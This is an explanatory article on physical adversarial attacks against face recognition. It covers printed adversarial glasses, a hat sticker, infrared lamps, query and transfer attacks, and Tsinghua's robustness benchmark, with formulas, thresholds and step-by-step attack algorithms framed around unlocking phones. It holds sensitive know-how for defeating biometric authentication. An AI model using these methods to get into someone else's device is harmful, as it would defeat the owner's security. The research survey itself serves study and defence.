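# Physical adversarial attacks on face recognition and the unlocking of phones with printed glasses

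## How a phone recognises a face and where an attack can enter

In a physical adversarial attack on face recognition, the attacker wears an object, such as a hat, a sticker or a pair of glasses, that makes the system mistake one person for another. Unlike an ordinary disguise, the object has a printed pattern that the attacker has computed to make a recognition model give a wrong answer. Researchers call any input altered to cause such an error an adversarial example. They call the alteration an adversarial patch when it stays inside one region, such as a glasses frame, so that a person can print and wear it.

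The first adversarial glasses date from 2016. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found 40 papers on such attacks from 2016 to 2024. Phones became the best-publicised target in January 2021, when the Beijing company RealAI announced that printed glasses had unlocked 19 Android models (Kang, 2021, *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*). RealAI is an AI security company that started in July 2018 with backing from Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It raised several hundred million yuan in its latest funding rounds, according to the Chinese venture-capital news item *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (投中网, 2026). Jun Zhu, Bosch AI Professor in Tsinghua's computer science department (Tsinghua University, 2026), leads a machine-learning group there whose members have published several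 of the methods behind attacks of this kind.

### One unlock attempt, stage by stage

Face unlock is a form of face verification, the task of deciding whether two face images show the same person. During setup, the phone captures the owner's face, then computes and stores an embedding of it. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, computed so that embeddings of the same person's face lie close together. At each later unlock attempt, the phone computes a new embedding and compares it with the stored one.

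Accounts divide the steps in between differently. *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019), a paper from a Tencent security laboratory, lists collection, preprocessing, liveness detection and feature matching. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds a check of image quality. The order also varies between products, but an attempt has to get through every stage.

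The first step is detection, in which software searches the camera image for a face. If it finds none, the process ends there. Android's published test rules for biometrics do not count a try as an attempt if the phone could not gather enough data for a match.

Alignment then turns, scales and crops the face so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same places every time. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark from the Tsinghua group, does both steps with MTCNN, a neural network that finds faces, and resizes the result to 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment rejects little by itself, but it limits an attacker because the shrinking removes any detail in a glasses pattern finer than one pixel of the small crop before the image reaches the recognition model.

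Liveness detection, also called face anti-spoofing, checks that the face in front of the camera is live and not a copy. Chen and colleagues describe several methods. Some analyse texture, since paper and screens reflect light differently from skin. Others use blinking and lip movement, or optical flow, the pattern of apparent motion across successive frames. Attention detection tests whether the eyes are open and directed at the device. This stage can reject photographs, replayed video and masks. In Cao and colleagues' pipeline, a quality check then scores the image between 0 and 1 and rejects it if it is too poor to match reliably.

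The recognition model computes the embedding only at this point. It produces a list of numbers for any image it receives, whether it shows the owner, a stranger or a pair of patterned glasses. The last stage compares the new embedding with the stored one and rejects the attempt if they are too far apart.

Matching and liveness detection do separate jobs. When Cao and colleagues presented a printed portrait of a client to such a pipeline, the matching stage identified the client correctly, but liveness detection rejected the portrait.

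### Distance, cosine and the threshold

"Too far apart" has an exact meaning. Write f(x) for the embedding that a model computes from a face image x. Yang and colleagues measure the squared distance between two embeddings:

D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

That is, subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences and add them up. The decision rule then needs a single further number, the threshold δ:

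same person if D(x₁, x₂) < δ, otherwise different people

Many papers use cosine similarity instead, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

cos(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖)

The two scales carry the same information whenever the model scales its embeddings to length 1, as face recognition models usually do. Multiplying out the squared distance gives ‖f(x₁)‖² + ‖f(x₂)‖² − 2 f(x₁) · f(x₂). The first two terms are each 1 and the product in the last one is now just the cosine, so

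distance = 2 − 2 × cosine

and thresholds convert the same way. Identical embeddings have cosine 1 and distance 0, embeddings at right angles have cosine 0 and distance 2, and opposite ones have cosine −1 and distance 4. For ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, the benchmark's distance threshold is 1.432, which makes the cosine threshold (2 − 1.432) / 2 = 0.284. The direction of the test flips on the way: the system accepts a distance *below* 1.432 or, equally, a cosine *above* 0.284.

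Other models have different thresholds. Yang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The distance thresholds and accuracies here are theirs, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Distance threshold | Cosine threshold | Angle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1.159 | 0.421 | 65.1° | 99.2% |
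| ArcFace | 1.432 | 0.284 | 73.5° | 99.5% |
| CosFace | 1.507 | 0.247 | 75.7° | 98.7% |
| MobileNet | 1.683 | 0.159 | 80.9° | 99.4% |

In a space of several hundred dimensions, the embeddings of unrelated people tend to lie nearly at right angles, so an angle of 73.5 degrees (a cosine of 0.284) is already unusually close. The figures cannot be compared across rows, because each model has its own embedding space. Commercial services may also use other scales. In the same benchmark, the threshold for Tencent's service is 51.23.

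For illustration, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with the owner's at (1, 0) and a stranger's at (0.2, 0.98). Their cosine is 0.2 and their squared distance is 1.6, so a system with ArcFace's threshold refuses the stranger. If a pair of glasses shifts the stranger's embedding to (0.3, 0.954), the cosine rises to 0.3, the squared distance falls to 1.4, and the phone unlocks. The shifted embedding is still much closer to the stranger's original than to the owner's, but an attack only has to move it past the threshold, so the maker's choice of threshold matters a great deal.

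### False acceptance, false rejection and the attacker

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. *Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018), a post by a Google security engineer, defines the false accept rate as how often the system takes another person for the owner, and the false reject rate as how often it fails to recognise the owner, who then has to try again. Mohan calls false acceptance a security concern and false rejection a usability problem.

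With a given model, a maker can make a phone easier for its owner to unlock only by making it easier for strangers too. Bad light, odd angles, stubble and new glasses each push the owner's fresh embedding away from the stored one. A maker who wants the phone to open at the first glance will loosen the threshold so that these poorer captures still pass. Lowering the cosine threshold from 0.4 to 0.3, for example, raises the distance threshold from 1.2 to 1.4. The owner then waits less often, but more strangers fall within the limit and an attacker needs to shift the embedding less. The Hacker News (2018) reported that some biometric scanners had higher false-acceptance rates for the sake of convenience. Liveness detection involves the same tradeoff. According to Chen and colleagues, an algorithm that has to work for people in sunglasses produces more false positives, and an attacker can create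 those difficult conditions on purpose.

Android's published requirements are a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000 and a false rejection rate of 10 per cent. The benchmark thresholds in the table are probably looser. ArcFace's 99.5 per cent accuracy means that it misclassifies about one pair in 200, counting false acceptances and false rejections together. A phone maker would most likely need a cosine threshold well above 0.284 to reduce false acceptances to 1 in 50,000. A patch that succeeds against a model at its benchmark threshold may therefore fail on a phone that uses the same model.

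The enrolled data can also change. Apple's *Facial matching security* says that if an iPhone fails to recognise a face but the match quality was above a certain level, and the user enters the passcode straight away, the phone takes another capture and adds the new embedding to the enrolled data for a limited number of matches.

These rates are of little use for judging attacks. A false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000 applies to randomly chosen strangers who are not trying to look like anyone else, and Mohan points out that neither measure accounts for an active attacker. Security engineers therefore count presentation attacks separately. These are attempts to fool a biometric sensor by showing it an object, such as a photograph, mask or adversarial patch. The spoof acceptance rate is the share of these attacks that a system accepts in a set test. In Android's procedure, a tester enrols at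 least ten different faces, makes at least ten attempts on each with a spoof of that face, and divides the number of unlocks by the number of attempts. Android uses the result, among other things, to sort biometrics into classes.

### Ordinary cameras and depth sensors

A presentation attack must imitate whatever the phone measures. 2D face unlock uses only the ordinary front camera, which captures a flat colour image or a short series of them. Its liveness detection must therefore infer from texture and movement whether the camera is facing a head or a sheet of paper.

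Depth-sensing face unlock also measures the shape of the face, usually with infrared light. Apple's *Biometric security* describes how Face ID, the system on current iPhones, works. The camera finds a face and confirms that the eyes are open and directed at the device. It then projects thousands of infrared dots, reads them to form a depth map, and takes a flat infrared image. To hinder spoofing, the phone captures depth maps and images in a random order and projects a pattern specific to the device. A neural network turns these data into a mathematical representation and compares it with the enrolled one, while a separate network, trained to spot photographs and masks, checks for spoofing. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person can unlock someone's phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000, a twentieth of the rate Android permits, and notes that prints and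 digital photographs contain no depth information.

Printed glasses leave the wearer's nose, cheeks and jaw as they were, so a pattern can alter the flat image but hardly the shape measured in the depth map. A pattern computed for an ordinary colour camera may also look quite different in infrared, where inks of contrasting colours can reflect much the same amount of light. Depth mapping and infrared imaging therefore make the attack harder but don't rule it out, and Face ID is designed to work with glasses on, so it has to tolerate some change around the eyes.

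2D face unlock is still in use. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that lab testers at the British consumer organisation Which? could still bypass face unlock on many new phones from major brands. The exceptions were iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few "Pro" Android models.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Attacks on face verification have one of two goals. In dodging, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised by computing a change that pushes the distance between their embedding and their own stored one above the threshold. This can help them evade surveillance but doesn't unlock a phone. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be accepted as a chosen other person and has to bring the distance to that person's embedding below the threshold. Yang and colleagues note that impersonation is generally harder. A likely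 reason is that a dodging attack succeeds anywhere outside the region around the attacker's stored embedding, whereas impersonation has to land inside the region around the target's.

The attacker's method for finding the right change depends on what they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, they have its architecture and parameters, so they can calculate how each pixel affects the distance and adjust the pixels step by step to move it in the direction they want. Normally only the manufacturer has this information for a phone, so attacks on phones are black-box attacks, which don't use the parameters.

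In a query-based attack, a type of black-box attack, the attacker submits an image, observes the result, changes the image slightly and submits it again. Cao and colleagues estimate that this usually takes between 10,000 and 1,000,000 queries. An online service may allow that many, but a phone shows only whether it has unlocked, and Apple allows five failed matches before requiring the passcode.

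In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes the pattern as a white-box attack on a substitute model they have access to, then tries the finished pattern on the target. This works to the extent that different models have learned similar features. Transferability is measured as the share of such patterns that also fool an unseen model. Transfer is the realistic route for someone who has only a few attempts to unlock a phone with printed glasses.

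It also matters where along the pipeline the attacker intervenes. A digital attack alters pixels after the camera has recorded them. Chen and colleagues built hardware that passed a computer's video output to an Android development board as though it came from the board's own camera, so that liveness detection met no paper or screen to find fault with. Apple's countermeasure is to sign the captured data digitally. A physical attack leaves the electronics alone and changes the scene in front of the lens. Wang and colleagues write the resulting image as

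x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the attacker's face image, p is the pattern and M is a mask with the value 1 where the glasses are and 0 everywhere else. Outside the mask the image remains the attacker's own face. All of the movement from one side of the threshold to the other has to come from the pixels inside it, and they have to keep their effect through printing, changing light, turns of the head and the camera's own processing.

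The same formula shows how a patch differs from a photograph held up to the camera. The photograph shows the owner's features, so its embedding lies close to the enrolled one without any computation, and the main obstacle is liveness detection. A person wearing a patch has a living face that blinks and moves, with real skin and depth. Liveness detection may still pick up the printed frame, but most of the cues it relies on are genuine. The hard part for the patch is the comparison of embeddings.

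A good result against photographs therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to patches. Android acknowledges this gap in its own test procedure, which primarily measures resistance to facsimiles of the owner's face and leaves out attacks with LEDs or printed patterns. It adds that nobody has yet shown these attacks to work against depth-based systems, but that they are possible in principle and the test would change if someone did.

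In most of the laboratory experiments on patches that Wang and colleagues survey, a volunteer wears the printed object, a camera photographs them, and the researchers feed the pictures to an open-source model or a commercial matching service. The success rate measures how the attack performs against the embedding and the comparison. Unless the researchers have added a liveness check, it doesn't show whether a complete phone would have let the attempt reach those stages.

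## The first adversarial eyeglasses, hats and query attacks, 2016 to 2019

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina made the first glasses with a computed adversarial pattern. They presented the glasses in *Accessorize to a Crime* at a computer security conference in October 2016. *Face De-Identification*, a 2026 survey, still treats that work as the foundation of physical attacks on face recognition.

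The team attacked classifiers, which take a face image and return a probability for each person on a fixed list. A phone instead compares one face with one enrolled embedding. One of the three classifiers was an existing network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. The team trained the other two on 10 and 143 people, and included three of its own members in both so that they could test the glasses on themselves. All the main experiments were white-box attacks.

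At first the researchers let the computer change any pixel of the face. In digital tests this worked every time, and the average change was only 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. But printing and scanning such patterns introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, far larger than the changes themselves, so the attack was useless outside the computer. The researchers therefore confined the changes to a glasses frame, which covers about 6.5 per cent of the aligned image, and let the colours there change as much as necessary.

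### Computing the frame

Write F(x) for the classifier's list of probabilities, r for the pattern on the frame and t for the person the attacker wants to be taken for. The pattern is the solution to

minimise over r:  Σ loss(F(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The loss falls as the probability of t rises. The sum runs over a set of photographs of the attacker, 30 to 50 in the experiments, because a pattern that works on a single photograph may fail if the wearer's expression or pose changes. For dodging, the program instead lowers the probability of the attacker's own name.

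TV stands for total variation, a measure of how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Cameras blur sharp jumps between adjacent pixels, so a pattern that relies on those jumps loses its effect in the photograph. Keeping total variation (TV) low, which means keeping the differences between adjacent pixels small, produces smooth patches of colour that also look more like something a person might wear.

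NPS is the non-printability score, which is needed because a printer can reproduce only some of the colours a screen can show. For each pixel of the pattern, the score multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and every colour in a sample of printable ones, so the product is zero if the pixel matches any of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much weight smoothness and printability get relative to fooling the classifier. The team also measured how its printer distorted colours and corrected for that before printing.

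Gradient descent minimises the total. It starts from a frame of one solid colour, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the total, adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeats this up to 300 times. In each round the program also shifts the frame by up to three pixels and turns it by up to four degrees, because real glasses don't sit in exactly the same place each time. One pattern took about four and a half hours to compute on a laptop and cost about 22 cents to print.

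### What three wearers achieved

Three authors wore the printed frames, fixed to real glasses, in a room without outside windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Dodging succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of the photographs. The lowest rate was for the first author, the only person in the ten-person classifier who wore glasses in the training photographs. The standard frame never hid him from that classifier, and he needed a larger one that covered 10 per cent of the image.

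Success in impersonation varied much more. The team chose targets at random and counted a photograph as a success if the classifier ranked the target as the most probable person. It then recounted, also requiring the target's probability to be at least 0.85 in the smaller classifier and 0.90 in the larger.

| People in classifier | Wearer | Target | Success rate | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
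| 10 | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | Second author | First author | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | First author | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Second author | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are less precise than they look because each row covers one wearer, one target and one session. The sample is six pairs, four of which got past the threshold at least some of the time. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some targets are especially hard for some people to reach. They also say that a success rate of one in six might be enough against a system with unlimited attempts, but perhaps not against one that limits them. Taken at face value, one in six would give nearly a 60 per cent chance of at least one success in the five tries that Apple allows. But the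 threshold column is a better guide to how a phone would respond, and both of these pairs score zero in it.

The experiment was also easier than unlocking a phone in other ways. The attackers had every parameter of the target model, and no liveness detection protected the classifiers. They did not need a photograph of the target, because the target was already one of the identities the classifier could output. To attack a phone, an attacker would first have to compute an embedding of the owner from a photograph.

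### The same glasses with a moving head

*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same team, shows how much the 2016 results depended on the wearer keeping fairly still. The team tested four classifiers by filming three wearers as they moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. With the 2016 method, the classifiers mistook the wearer for the target in an average of 31 per cent of the video images. In six of the 12 pairings of wearer and classifier, the classifier did not make this mistake in any image.

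The new method trains one network, the generator, to design the glasses and a second, the discriminator, to distinguish those designs from real ones. The team made 16,680 training images from photographs of glasses on sale. The generator also receives a training signal from the face classifier, whose parameters stay fixed, so it learns to produce patterns that look like ordinary glasses and cause the wrong identification. A single weight sets the balance between these two goals. To cope with movement, the team photographed each attacker in glasses with small green markers and used the markers to fit the pattern to each pose.

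The average impersonation rate rose to 68 per cent, but that figure excludes the targets the team had to abandon. When a target proved impossible, usually because the printer could not produce the colours the pattern needed, the team drew another at random, and it went through 22 targets to fill the 12 pairings. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone must impersonate its owner and cannot switch to an easier target. In four of the 12 pairings, no video image exceeded the classifier's threshold. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), a later study of worn patterns, calls these experiments limited in size.

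In separate tests, the wearers kept still while the team varied the light from a dim corridor's level to a bright shop's, and impersonation succeeded 61 per cent of the time on average. Head angle mattered more than lighting, and for one of the two network designs, turning or tilting the head by ten degrees roughly halved the odds of success. The team also tried the filmed dodging attacks made for one design on the other, and between 20 and 52 per cent of the successful images still worked. It did not report the same test for impersonation.

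The generator mainly improved the glasses' appearance. In a survey of 301 people, participants judged its glasses to be real designs 47 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for actual designs and just over 30 per cent for the 2016 patterns. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that appearance may not matter for unlocking a phone, which can be done with nobody watching.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

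Random shifts of the frame and sets of photographs are special cases of a more general technique. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named it expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ that makes the target answer y as probable as possible. This one looks for an x′ that does so on average, over a whole range T of simulated viewing conditions t:

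maximise over x′:  E [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ],  with t drawn from T

E means the average, d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x, and λ sets how much that difference counts. A transformation t might rotate the image, enlarge it, darken it, add camera noise or imitate a printer's colour errors. The program can't average over infinitely many transformations, so at each step it draws a random batch, calculates how the pattern should change for each one, and applies the average change. Each simulated transformation must be differentiable so that the program can calculate how a change to the pattern alters the final picture.

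For printed glasses and face verification, with M as the mask for the frame and p as the pattern, the corresponding problem is

minimise over p:  E ‖f(t((1 − M) · x + M · p)) − f(x_owner)‖²

Suppose one pattern reduces the distance between the attacker's and the owner's face embeddings to 1.0 when the attacker faces the camera, but leaves it at 2.0 when the head is turned. A second pattern gives distances of 1.35 and 1.40. A program given only the frontal photograph would choose the first pattern. But the second has the lower average distance, 1.375 compared with 1.5, and only the second stays below ArcFace's benchmark threshold of 1.432 in both views.

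Athalye and colleagues tested the technique on an object classifier, using 3D-printed models. They photographed a turtle with a computed surface pattern 100 times from many viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the pictures and a turtle in two. It labelled a patterned baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. This was strong evidence that a printed pattern can still fool a classifier when the angle and light change. But the team also found that making a pattern work in a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Glasses leave less room for such changes than a whole turtle shell, because they cover only a few per cent of the face.

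### A sticker on a hat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), at Lomonosov Moscow State University and Huawei's Moscow research centre, applied this approach to a modern embedding model. *AdvHat* attacked ArcFace with a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. ArcFace compares embeddings, so this experiment is closer to the comparison inside a phone than the attacks on classifiers were.

A flat sticker bends when it goes round a hat. The program models the bend by laying the sticker on a curved surface with the equation z = a · x², where x is the horizontal position, z the depth and a the sharpness of the curve. It recalculates x so that the length measured along the paper stays the same. It then tilts the sticker, since the front of a hat leans back, and pastes it onto a photograph of 600 by 600 pixels. Only after that does it align the face and shrink the picture to the 112 by 112 pixels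 that ArcFace receives. The order matters because shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, and a sticker pasted straight onto the small picture would have edges of the wrong colour. The program varies the bend, tilt and position slightly in each batch, as expectation over transformation requires, and minimises

cos(e_x, e_a) + λ · TV

Here e_x is the embedding of the person with the sticker and e_a that of an ordinary photograph of the same person. Komkov and Petiushko left out the printability score, which made no difference in their experiments. When the program could change the sticker's position, it always moved the sticker down towards the eyes, so the volunteers pulled the hat down to match. The finished patterns resembled raised eyebrows.

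Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part. In most cases the sticker reduced the cosine similarity between the wearer and their own photograph by more than 0.5, compared with the same hat without it. The two exceptions were children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate, because it would depend on the threshold, but they cite ArcFace thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823 for different uses. With the sticker, nine of the ten wearers had a similarity of 0.2 or less, so they would have gone unrecognised at any of those thresholds, or at the 0.284 from the Tsinghua benchmark.

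The stickers were less effective but still worked in further photographs of four of the volunteers, taken with the head turned or tilted or the light changed. They also lowered similarity scores in other recognition models, but by less. The researchers note that the test set was very small.

Komkov and Petiushko tested only dodging. To open someone else's phone, the sticker would have to raise the wearer's similarity to the owner from near zero to above the threshold.

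### Infrared light

Other researchers used infrared light instead of ink. People cannot see it, but camera sensors register some of it and render it as pale purple. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, mounted small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap and pointed them at the wearer's face. They contrast this with earlier devices that shone light into the camera to swamp it with noise.

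Three lamps were enough for dodging, and the software found no face in a five-second video. On a phone, this would only make the unlock attempt fail at the detection stage.

For impersonation, a program modelled each infrared lamp's light as a round spot that fades towards its edge. It searched for spot positions, sizes and strengths that would bring the wearer's FaceNet embedding close to the victim's. FaceNet treated two faces as a match if the distance between their embeddings was below 1.242. One experimenter tried to impersonate four victims and, after adjusting the lamps, got below the threshold for all four. The team didn't recruit more people because it estimated that the infrared on the skin was 1.5 times as strong as sunlight.

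The four victims all had a starting distance from the experimenter below 1.4. In a larger computer simulation, with three attackers and a standard collection of face photographs, the success rate fell as the starting distance grew. The program found a suitable arrangement of spots for 73 to 76 per cent of victims who started between 1.242 and 1.4, about 47 per cent of those between 1.4 and 1.55, and 14 to 19 per cent of those between 1.55 and 1.7. The simulation did not include anyone further away. On average the spots cut the distance by about 0.23. Unrelated people tend to be about 2 apart, so an attacker would usually need more than three times that reduction to get under the threshold. The method is therefore mainly useful to someone who already resembles the victim.

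It also relied on feedback that a phone does not provide. The experimenter watched the current distance to the victim on a computer screen and moved the lamps by hand until the distance was low enough, for up to ten minutes per victim. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a successor from the same year that projected a computed pattern onto the face.

### Attacks that only ask questions

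The methods so far need the target model's parameters, at least as the researchers tested them. In the 2016 paper, Sharif and colleagues also made a first attempt at an attack without them. They trained a ten-person classifier on Face++, a commercial online service that kept its model hidden but returned the three most probable names for each picture, with confidence scores.

The team searched with particle swarm optimisation. The program submits 25 random glasses patterns, then moves each one partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best version of any of the 25, and submits them again. If the target's name is missing from the top three, the scores can't guide the search towards the target, so the program first aims for someone who is in the top three and works towards the target from there. The team tried four pairs of attacker and target, three times each. Every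 run succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair.

Those numbers are far below the 10,000 or more queries that Cao and colleagues say a query-based attack usually needs. But the target only had to rank first among ten people, and the program could use the scores to check whether it was getting closer. The test was also purely digital, with no printed glasses. Even the easiest pair took a full round of the swarm, five times as many attempts as Apple permits.

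Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, studied an attacker who gets no scores and learns only whether the system accepted the face, as with a phone. The paper was a collaboration between Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua, Tencent's AI laboratory and a researcher in Hong Kong, and appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

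Without scores, an attacker who starts from their own face learns almost nothing, since nearly every small change brings the same refusal. The search therefore starts from the opposite end, with a photograph of the target, which the system accepts. It then changes this picture little by little into the attacker's photograph, and keeps only changes after which the system still says yes. Formally, with x for the attacker's photograph and x* for the current picture, the algorithm minimises the distance between x* and x on the condition that the system accepts x*. Each round uses one query:

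1. The algorithm draws a random change on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 colour pixels. That is 6,075 numbers, where the full 112-by-112 image has 37,632.
2. It keeps about one in 20 of these numbers, with a preference for positions where changes have worked before, and sets the others to zero.
3. It enlarges the result to full size by interpolation.
4. It adds a small step towards the attacker's photograph, μ · (x − x*).
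5. It submits the new picture. If the system accepts it and it is closer to x than the old one, it becomes the new x*. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. After a success, it increases the variation in the directions that worked. It also adjusts μ continually so that about one try in five succeeds: a larger step makes faster progress but more often ends in a refusal.

The method is called the evolutionary attack because it resembles evolution, with random variation and survival of the better candidate. The fourth step is essential because a purely random change hardly ever brings the picture closer to x. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one that leads to x. Dong and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often a random change succeeds. With their step size and equal variation in all 37,632 dimensions, the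 limit works out at about one success in 35,000 queries.

They compared the method with earlier ones on 500 pairs of different people from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The figures here are for impersonation against ArcFace. Each is the typical remaining difference per pixel from the attacker's photograph, on the 0-to-255 scale, calculated from the mean squared errors in the paper.

| Queries | Evolutionary attack | Boundary attack | Optimisation-based attack |
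|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.3 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 24.5 | 21.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

According to Dong and colleagues, about 2,000 queries are enough to produce a picture that people cannot distinguish from the attacker's original. Their method's advantage over the others is greatest at a few thousand queries and almost disappears at 100,000.

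The commercial test used Tencent's online face verification service, which accepts two uploaded pictures and returns a similarity score. The team converted the score to a yes or no by setting its own threshold of 90. With ten pairs of people and at most 10,000 queries per pair, the attack left a difference of about 13 per pixel, compared with about 33 for both older methods. It had achieved roughly the same result on ArcFace with a tenth of the queries, so the commercial system was harder to fool but still vulnerable.

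The search starts with a picture of the owner's face, and a phone that accepted that picture would already be unlocked. The thousands of queries that follow only make the accepted picture look like the attacker, which is useful where a person might inspect the upload but pointless to a thief. The finished picture would also fail once printed, because its changes cover the whole face and typically amount to between 1 and 13 per pixel, less than the average printing error of 22.9 that Sharif's team had measured.

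An attacker could instead wear printed glasses and change the pattern after each refusal, but five refusals in a row give almost no information about how to change it. The remaining option is to develop the pattern on a substitute model and transfer it, an approach the Tsinghua group tried with printed patches in 2021.

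## Tsinghua's robustness benchmark for face recognition, 2020

An attacker who computes a glasses pattern on a substitute model relies on the phone's own model having similar weaknesses. The attack papers of 2016 to 2019 gave little idea how likely this was, because each used different models, photographs and thresholds. For the RobFR benchmark, Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua ran the same attacks on many models under the same conditions. The group published the first version in July 2020 as *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* and revised it in September 2021. The revision covers 15 ordinary models, nine models with a defence, and the commercial services of Microsoft and Tencent. All its attacks alter digital photographs, so it does not test printed or worn objects.

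### Three ways to score an attack

The benchmark first limits how much the attacker may change. If x is the original photograph and x* the altered one, the attack has to satisfy

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Two norms measure the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε is the most any single colour value may change. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot by leaving the others unchanged.

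The attack success rate is the share of test pairs on which the attack reaches its goal within that limit. For impersonation, with yᵢ for the target's photograph in pair i and δ for the threshold, it is

ASR(ε) = (number of pairs with D(x*ᵢ, yᵢ) < δ) / (number of pairs)

For dodging, both photographs show the same person and the condition is D > δ.

The minimum perturbation is the smallest ε at which the attack works on a given pair, and the benchmark reports the median over all pairs. A larger median means a more robust model. The reported median is an upper limit on the true one, since a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

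Plotting the success rate against ε gives a curve that includes both other measures. Its height at each ε is the success rate for that limit, and it crosses 50 per cent at the median minimum perturbation. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) plots such a curve for dodging images computed on three recognition models and tested on a fourth, with results averaged over the four possible choices of test model.

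| Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |

The median lies between 12 and 16. These models would look nearly safe if tested only at a limit of 8, and nearly defenceless if tested only at 32.

### Momentum and hidden landmarks

The benchmark's iterative attacks follow the gradient, as the program behind the 2016 glasses did. The score J(x*) rises as the altered face x* gets closer to the attack's goal. For impersonation, J can be the negative squared distance between the altered face's embedding and the target's. The basic attack repeatedly changes every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises J. This works quickly on the substitute model, but the result often depends on peculiarities of that model and fails on others.

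In 2018, members of Zhu's group added momentum to the procedure:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇J(x*) / ‖∇J(x*)‖₁

x*_new = clip(x* + α · sign(g_new))

The gradient ∇J gives how strongly J responds to each colour value. Dividing it by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients from all rounds on the same scale. The running total g sums these scaled gradients, and μ sets how much of the old total carries over. The sign function keeps only the direction of the total for each colour value, and clip pulls back any value past the limit ε.

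Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 0.4, 0.5 and −0.3 in three rounds, and μ is 1. The basic attack would raise the pixel twice and then lower it. With momentum, the running totals are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, so the attack raises the pixel all three times. Momentum keeps the attack moving in directions that help in most rounds, despite an occasional contrary gradient, and these directions are more likely to work on other models too.

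Yang and colleagues added a step specific to faces, the landmark-guided cutout. Landmarks are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. While calculating the gradient, the program blanks out small areas around randomly chosen landmarks:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇J(M · x*) / ‖∇J(M · x*)‖₁

The mask M is 0 in the hidden areas and 1 elsewhere. It applies only during the calculation, so the finished picture shows the whole face.

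Hiding landmarks helps because different recognition models give different weights to the parts of a face. A pattern might raise the cosine similarity to the target by 0.30 on the substitute model, with 0.25 of that coming from changes around one eye. If another model gives that eye little weight, so that the same changes add only 0.05, the total rise drops to 0.10. Hiding the eye in some rounds forces the program to find gains around the nose, mouth and cheeks as well, so the attack no longer depends on one feature. Expectation over transformation works on the same principle, but it varies light and angles instead of hiding landmarks.

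The step can't be applied directly to glasses, because blanking out the area around the eyes would also hide much of the pattern on the frame, and the frame's effect can't be shifted to the mouth.

### Accuracy, architecture and the size of the network

Yang and colleagues concluded that higher accuracy had not made models more robust. MobileNet, for example, scored 99.4 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, higher than FaceNet or CosFace. Yet the small networks for mobile devices, including MobileNet, did worst in the benchmark, as an attacker could fool them with the smallest changes.

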